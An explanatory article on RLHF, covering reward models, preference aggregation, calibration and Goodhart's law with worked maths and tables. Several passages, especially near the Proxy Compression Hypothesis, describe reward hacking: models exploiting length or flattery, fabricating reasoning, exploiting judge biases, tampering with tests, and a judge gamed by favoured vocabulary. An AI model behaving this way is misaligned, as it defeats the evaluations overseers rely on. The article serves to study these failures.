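# Reward hacking, overconfidence and related failures of training language models on a single learned reward

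## How a language model is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer and gives each answer a single score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and other developers have used it for their own models.

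The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for an answer's true quality, which nobody can compute directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on applying the method to language models, warned about the difference between the two. If the same people supply the training judgements and the final evaluation, a good result shows that the model fits their judgements but leaves open whether those judgements capture what anyone cares about. Models also have an incentive "to exploit idiosyncracies of the labeling process".

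### One prompt through the pipeline

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

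The first step towards that second kind of behaviour is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for this step in training OpenAI's InstructGPT. One copy of the fine-tuned model then stays fixed as the reference model, while reward training changes another copy, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are whole answers, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

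In the standard pipeline, developers next sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model and collect comparisons, in which a person picks the answer they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries, though in PRISM the two answers came from different models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. The label records only that preference, so nobody can tell from it whether the person chose the answer for the name, its length or its careful tone.

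OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and had them rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the comparisons are noisy.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer removed and a new layer in its place that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect that number to the comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

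$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training minimises the average of the following loss over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost:

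$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer two points higher than the Zuma answer, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it scores the Zuma answer two points higher, the loss is 2.13, and the update raises the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 1 and 3 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 101 and 103. More generally, adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to $r(x,y)$ leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The data therefore determine only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. A score of zero has no particular meaning, and an answer that scores 5 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. The label is the same whether someone picks the better of two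 good answers or the less bad of two bad ones. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero, which is convenient for the training algorithm but adds no information about quality.

### What the policy update aims at

In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Raising the score alone would be risky, since the reward model has only ever seen comparisons between answers of the kind that the fine-tuned model gives. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

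$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each nat of divergence subtracts from the objective.

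This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a method of their own:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is computed by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then dividing by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is best because the objective for a single prompt, written in terms of $\pi^*$, is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$. Adding an offset $f(x)$ to the reward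 multiplies every answer's term by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the offsets that the comparisons leave undetermined do not affect the result at this stage.

To illustrate the effect of $\beta$, suppose the reference model has three possible answers to the question about South Africa. It names Zuma with probability 0.70 (score 0) and Ramaphosa with probability 0.29 (score 1). With probability 0.01, it gives a long, courteous reply that names nobody, which the reward model mistakenly scores 2.

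| Policy | Zuma | Ramaphosa | Names nobody | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 3.58 |

With a large $\beta$, the policy stays near the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks down the table, the average score keeps rising, but the probability of the right answer first rises and then collapses. The mistaken score for the empty reply did little damage while that reply was rare. Small errors matter because of the exponential. A one-point lead multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. An answer with probability zero under the reference model keeps probability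 zero whatever its score.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text, so training approaches the optimum by sampling. Early RLHF systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update. Real training runs stop short of the optimum.

### Methods that replace part of the pipeline

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without updating the policy. The model draws $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The number of answers, $n$, replaces $\beta$ as the control on how strongly the procedure optimizes the score. Each question requires $n$ times as much generation. If the reward model is flawed, a larger $n$ makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the flaw, as Liu and colleagues point out.

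Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around, to get $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. In a comparison both answers belong to the same prompt, so the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

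$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO trains the policy directly on the stored comparisons, without sampling answers during training. It still assumes that one number per answer explains people's choices. That number is implicit in the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the answer.

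Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", kept the RLHF objective and gave an answer a fixed reward $\alpha$ if the program found it correct and 0 otherwise. The program might compare a final number with the known solution, or test whether an answer obeys a formatting instruction. No one has to estimate people's preferences, but the method works only where a program can check the answer, so it can't be used to improve tone or tact. Developers therefore combine the two kinds of reward. The final stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made verifiable rewards famous, mixed them with preference-based reward models. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train many specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distil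 them into one.

### Confidence and calibration

A single score for a whole answer doesn't include a separate score for how confident the model should be. Researchers use calibration to measure whether a model's confidence is meaningful. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a perfectly calibrated model as one whose predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct a fraction $p$ of the time. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

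A language model's "confidence" can mean at least two quantities. Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks, such as "I am 80% sure". Users normally see only the text, so they have to judge the model's confidence from what it states, its hedges and its refusals. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

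The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers in three bins.

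| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The ECE is 0.125, and most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is badly overconfident. ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the model's slight underconfidence in the lowest bin also adds to the total. ECE also depends on where the bins fall, and a useless model can get a perfect score. These answers are right 56% of the time, so a model that reported 56% confidence on every answer would have an ECE of zero.

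A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its token-probability confidence on the same questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five models, stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, got 16% of the questions right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.50 by token probability and 0.78 by stated confidence.

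Even token probability is an unstable measure of confidence, because it depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. Average token confidence was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, that change reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE. A claim that a training method damages calibration therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of confidence and how it was measured. Developers of the best-known models seldom report either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

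### Four failures and one proposed cause

Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without raising true quality, or while lowering it. A model is overconfident when the confidence it states or implies is higher than the rate at which it is right. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. Poor behaviour outside the training data is a drop in true quality on prompts or answers unlike those the policy or the reward model learned from.

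All four faults turn up in models that have gone through RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list invented facts and confident errors among the faults of deployed systems. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute a wide range of faults, including hallucinated justifications, to compressing many human aims into one score and then optimising for it. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Compression cannot be the whole explanation, since a single score can rank answers well for a particular task, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. A fault seen after reward training may also have been there before it.

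Experiments can test the hypothesis that the four failures share a cause. If it is right, each failure should get worse as training optimizes the score more strongly, and should lessen when the score captures more of what people want. If a failure is already present in the base model, or persists when the reward is accurate, the shared cause can't fully explain it.

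## What is lost when many aims become one number

Combining many aims into one score can explain a failure only if the score leaves out something that mattered. A reward model's score combines several criteria, so a helpful answer with one dangerous detail and a dull but entirely safe answer might both score 5. It also combines the judgments of people who disagree, and it may not reflect how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another. It has no margin of error, so nobody can tell a well-supported score from a guess. Some of these losses would occur with any single number, while others arise because developers train the reward model on comparisons or train it badly.

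### Several criteria in one score

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether one number can represent several aims. Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence. They argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, tradeoffs over time and attitudes to risk, and that it can come from human feedback. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises.

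Suppose one answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. Neither of the first two beats the third on both counts, and a developer who wants some of each would choose the third. A weighted average never ranks it first, because whatever the weights, one of the other two gets at least 0.5. A reward could instead be the lower of the two scores, which is still one number per answer. The three answers would then get 0, 0 and 0.4, and the third would rank first.

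Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, such as ranking answers by truth and using helpfulness only to break ties. If both are measured on continuous scales, no single number can reproduce that order. With whole-number marks from 0 to 10, eleven times the truth mark plus the helpfulness mark does reproduce it. Even then, the priority fails when outcomes are uncertain, because training maximises the average score. Training would favour a 5% risk of losing a point of truth, which lowers the average score by 0.55, if it gained a point of helpfulness, which raises the score by 1.

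Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. The core of their answer is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The average of a single number can represent preferences between uncertain outcomes if and only if those preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: any two outcomes are either ranked or tied.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
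- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into both options leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: for a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

Strict priorities violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about delay, for rewards that depend only on the latest step. This condition matters less in RLHF, where the reward model scores the whole answer.

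Completeness is the condition that most obviously fits human judgements poorly. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a scalar reward can encode only goals that involve no incomparability or incommensurability. But someone comparing a fast, risky route with a slow, safe one may think neither is better without thinking they are equal. Developers usually force a choice or discard the comparison. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let annotators answer "incomparable" and represent their preferences with several numbers. This makes training harder. They prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

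Vamplew and colleagues also argue that, even if a scalar can express the present goal, an agent that has seen only the total has no basis for adapting when the goal changes, while one that learns about each objective separately can adapt. Gans (2026) makes a similar point with an economic model in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. In this model, RLHF helps when the objective is stable and the reward matches it. When users' aims differ or change, fixing one weighting during training imposes a "capability tax", because the policy becomes less useful for other weightings. Fixing the weights in advance can still be better if users would struggle to apply their own preferences to a fuller output.

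For single answers, Silver and colleagues are mostly right that one number can in principle express many tradeoffs, but developers may still learn the wrong number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tested this in *Distributional Preference Learning* with a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

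| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The merged model's preferences were a compromise that nobody had chosen, because the merged data omitted which criterion each rater had used. A scalar can express "be helpful unless it is harmful", so the compromise was not due to a limit of scalars. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive, including a rater's criterion, identity, income or mood. The experiment measured reward models' preferences and did not train a policy on them.

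### Strength of preference

Suppose annotators compare two answers, A and B, and the benefit of an answer to a person lies between 0 and 1.

| Group | Share of annotators | Benefit of A | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Strongly prefers B | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A and 40% strongly prefer response B, and B does much more good on average. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts A's score $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ above B's. The labels would be identical if the 60% cared deeply and the 40% hardly at all, so neither more labels nor a larger reward model can correct the ranking.

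Policy training can then widen the majority's lead. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy favours A with odds of $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ it chooses A 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. It chooses A 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what happens with any number of answers. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other answers, and it takes its name from an old voting rule. Their theorem is that the fitted scores rank answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts:

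$$\hat r(a) > \hat r(b) \iff \mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b), \qquad \mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, with a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models are trained on limited data from unevenly sampled pairs, so the match is only approximate.

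Under the Borda count, adding a third answer, C, can reverse the ranking of A and B even if nobody changes their mind about those two. If the 60% rank C last and the 40% place it between B and A, A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the fitted reward now ranks B first. The 60% could return A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport.

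The Borda count uses each person's ranking of the answers, so a large difference in benefit counts only to the extent that other answers fall in between. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The learned reward therefore favours leaving the grants out, even though the information is very valuable to the students who need it. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good, since serving whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

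The loss does not always change the ranking of answers. Hidden context can make people's benefit from each answer vary randomly. If this variation has the same distribution for every answer and is independent between answers, the fitted scores rank answers by average benefit, given a mild condition on the distribution's shape. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method that uses only which answers people preferred will get this ranking wrong for some population, even with unlimited comparisons.

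People do not always pick their favourite, and this inconsistency helps. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone who gets benefit $u(A)$ from A and $u(B)$ from B picks A with probability $\sigma(k(u(A)-u(B)))$, where a larger $k$ means more consistent choices. The formula gives these results for the two groups above.

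| Consistency $k$ | Comparisons won by A | Fitted score of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | −0.25 |
| 5 | 38% | −0.49 |
| 10 | 44% | −0.25 |
| 20 | 53% | +0.11 |
| Always the favourite | 60% | +0.41 |

At $k = 5$, people with a slight preference for A still choose B 38% of the time, while people with a strong preference for B almost never choose A. How often people choose the option they like less therefore carries some information about how much they care, but that information disappears as choices become more consistent.

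Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of the trained policy. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $k/2$. At $k = 10$, this means that for some population the best policy would do about five times as much good as the trained one. The distortion of RLHF is at least about $k$ without a KL constraint, and can grow exponentially in $k$ with one. DPO does no better under the same assumptions. Because these are worst cases, we can infer little from them about a typical dataset. But they do show that part of the loss comes from the comparisons themselves and part from fitting a single reward for what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user".

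### People who disagree

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues derived an impossibility result for populations made up of distinct groups. They assume a finite number of groups, Bradley-Terry preferences, and a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features of the answer. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit everyone's comparisons and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$. Then

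$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data and $D$ is the bound on the features. The quantity $\epsilon$, which must be positive, measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. The reason is easiest to see with two groups. Pooling averages their preferences, so a group that supplies a tenth of the labels sits nine-tenths of the way from its own preferences to the other group's.

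A second bound follows for the policy. With a KL penalty, a policy trained on the pooled reward serves group $u$ worse than a policy trained for that group alone. The minimum loss grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive, and as the penalty weakens. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this, because one policy can't be ideal for groups that want different things, even with a separate reward for each group. The theorem adds that the pooled reward shifts the loss onto small, unusual groups.

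Chakraborty and colleagues checked the effect on reward models by having GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes. They varied each group's share of the training data and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column below is calculated from their figures and weights each group by that share.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
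|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss. A developer who tested it on people drawn in the same proportions would see 69% accuracy, the same as with balanced groups, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

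### Preferences that run in a circle

Disagreement can also leave the pooled data without any consistent ranking. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but their pooled comparisons form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

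To reproduce a win rate of 67%, the Bradley-Terry model needs a score difference of $\log 2 = 0.69$. The three differences around the circle would therefore have to sum to 2.08. But for any scores at all,

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big) + \big(r(C)-r(A)\big) = 0.$$

The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, against 0.637 for a model that predicted the true win rates, and further training cannot close the difference. Equal scores aren't necessarily wrong, because no answer is better than the others on average if all three annotators care equally. The scores omit the pattern of disagreement, which a policy may or may not need.

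In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) studied how such preference cycles interact with the features that a reward model extracts from an answer. Two answers with the same features must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor, into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. Agreement cost comes from preferences that no scalar score can fit when answers are represented only by their features. Finer features reduce embedding loss, but they can increase agreement cost by exposing cycles.

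The split is exact, but the tradeoff also assumes that each annotator's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, that each finer set of features keeps every distinction the coarser one made, and that the reward's predictions are no more extreme than the win rates visible through the features. Under these assumptions, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on each part of the split. As the features become finer, one bound rises and the other falls. The same argument applies to DPO.

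They conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse overall. However, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, finer features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, because they still allow any scoring that coarser features allow. In the three-answer example, the total excess loss is 0.057 per comparison both for features that fail to separate A from C, where it is all embedding loss, and for features that separate every answer, where it is all agreement cost. In experiments on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, the two parts moved as predicted, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Any rise beyond that level must come from something other than the split, such as the limits on the scores or an imperfect fit.

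How common cycles are matters more than whether they exist. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu, Long and others that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, but a single cycle among thousands of answers reduces agreement very little. The loss of agreement depends on how often three randomly chosen answers form a cycle and on how lopsided the votes are.

### Uncertainty about the score

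The best-fitting score difference between A and B is 0.41 whether A wins 6 comparisons out of 10 or 6,000 out of 10,000. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.7 in the first case and from 0.37 to 0.45 in the second. The training objective uses only the score, so it treats the two cases alike.

More data shrinks that kind of uncertainty, but it does not remove the spread that comes from hidden context. An even split in the votes might mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the population loves A and the other half loves B. To estimate the spread from hidden context, which an ordinary reward model discards, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer. In one version, hidden context accounted for an estimated 11% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels, 23% when it was trained on harmlessness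 labels and 47% when it was trained on both. In a second version, the figures were 37%, 47% and 59%. The shares depend on the model, but merging the two sets of labels raised the share in both versions.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues at the Fudan NLP Group based their Proxy Compression Hypothesis on losses like these. An answer has many features $z$, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. What people want depends on all of them, so $r^*(x,y) = f(z; x,y)$. The evaluator computes $e(x,y) = C(z; x,y)$, where $C$ discards information, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator may rate a fabricated argument as highly as a valid proof.

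The hypothesis combines this compression with two other forces, which Wang and colleagues call amplification and co-adaptation. In amplification, training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and a fabricated argument is often easier to produce than a valid proof. In co-adaptation, developers revise the evaluator, the policy trains against the revised version, and the two end up with the same blind spots.

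Wang and colleagues expect the exploitation to escalate as policies become more capable. A policy may begin by exploiting surface features such as length or flattery, then invent reasoning that ends in the right answer. Later it may exploit a judge's known biases, or tamper with the tests if it has the tools.

Amplification can occur without any change to a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which one language model judged the reasons another gave for its findings. A revision to the second model's prompt introduced vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This case supports compression and amplification, but it does not test co-adaptation, the third force, because that requires an evaluator that can also change,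 and this judge was fixed.

The hypothesis predicts that failures worsen with stronger optimisation and lessen as the score captures more of the aims. It also implies that repairs will not last, because new exploits should appear that take advantage of flaws the repaired evaluator still misses. The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be a failure that grew during training on a reward that ranked answers correctly.

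Every evaluator captures only part of what people want, so after any failure someone can find information that the score left out. A fair test has to name the missing information in advance and show that it changes which answers score highest. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the difference between the true and the proxy reward, but that difference alone is a poor guide, because a constant offset can make it large without changing how answers rank.

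The operator $C$ also covers defects that need different fixes. If a reward model overrates long answers because it was trained on too few comparisons, more comparisons may correct this. The merged helpfulness and harmlessness data needed one extra label per comparison. When annotators report only their favourites, developers must ask a different question to learn how much people care. Only incomparable aims and strict priorities need something other than a single number.

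## Why optimising an imperfect reward can lower true quality

A score that omits part of what makes an answer good can still pick better answers than chance would. Whether raising the score eventually makes answers worse depends on how large its rare errors are and whether its errors tend to go with low quality. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Stated that broadly, the law is false, because some imperfect measures stay useful however strongly one optimises them.

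### Errors unrelated to quality

In the mildest case, the proxy reward $r$ of an answer is its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$ that is independent of quality. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, then

$$r = q + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\; r.$$

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected true quality of 2. The other two points are, on average, error, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors.

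The score overstates the gain in quality, but that is no reason to optimise less, because quality still rises. If quality and error both have variance 1, the best of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25, and the best of 1,000 has 4.58 and 2.29. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective behaves in the same way. At a divergence of $D$ nats from the reference model, its average score is $2\sqrt{D}$ and its average quality is $\sqrt{D}$, so average quality and its gap from the score both grow without limit as $D$ increases.

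Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the error depend on quality but kept both normally distributed. The numerator of the fraction then becomes the covariance between quality and score, $\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,e)$. This is negative only if high scores went with low quality from the start, so normal errors cannot make quality rise and then fall. They also show that the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring answers shrinks to zero even while the quality of those answers keeps rising, so a weak correlation there is not evidence of harm.

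Errors with a different distribution can cause true quality to decline. Suppose quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model measures it exactly, except that a flaw adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of its quality.

| Keep only answers scoring above | Share of answers kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.27 |
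| 3 | 0.23% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.13 |

Score and quality have a correlation of 0.95 across all the answers, but quality still falls when selection keeps less than roughly the top 1%. At that cutoff, about a tenth of the selected answers are there because of the flaw. That share rises to 43% among answers scoring above 3 and 97% among those scoring above 4.

The decline in the table stops at zero, the average quality before any selection. Independent errors can cancel the gain from optimisation but cannot lower average quality below the reference model's. Among answers with the same error, a higher score means higher quality, so favouring high scores cannot lower the group's average. Since error is independent of quality, every such group starts with the same average, so favouring some groups over others cannot lower the overall average either. This holds for best-of-n sampling and for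 the KL-penalised optimum. If a trained policy does worse than its reference model, something other than independent error is probably contributing.

How much of the gain disappears depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses several distributions of quality and error, with errors independent of quality. When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, expected quality plateaus as the score rises. If the two have the same standard deviation, an answer has an expected quality of 0.74 whether it scores 1 or 10. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, the correlation between score and quality turns negative among top scorers, and further selection lowers quality.

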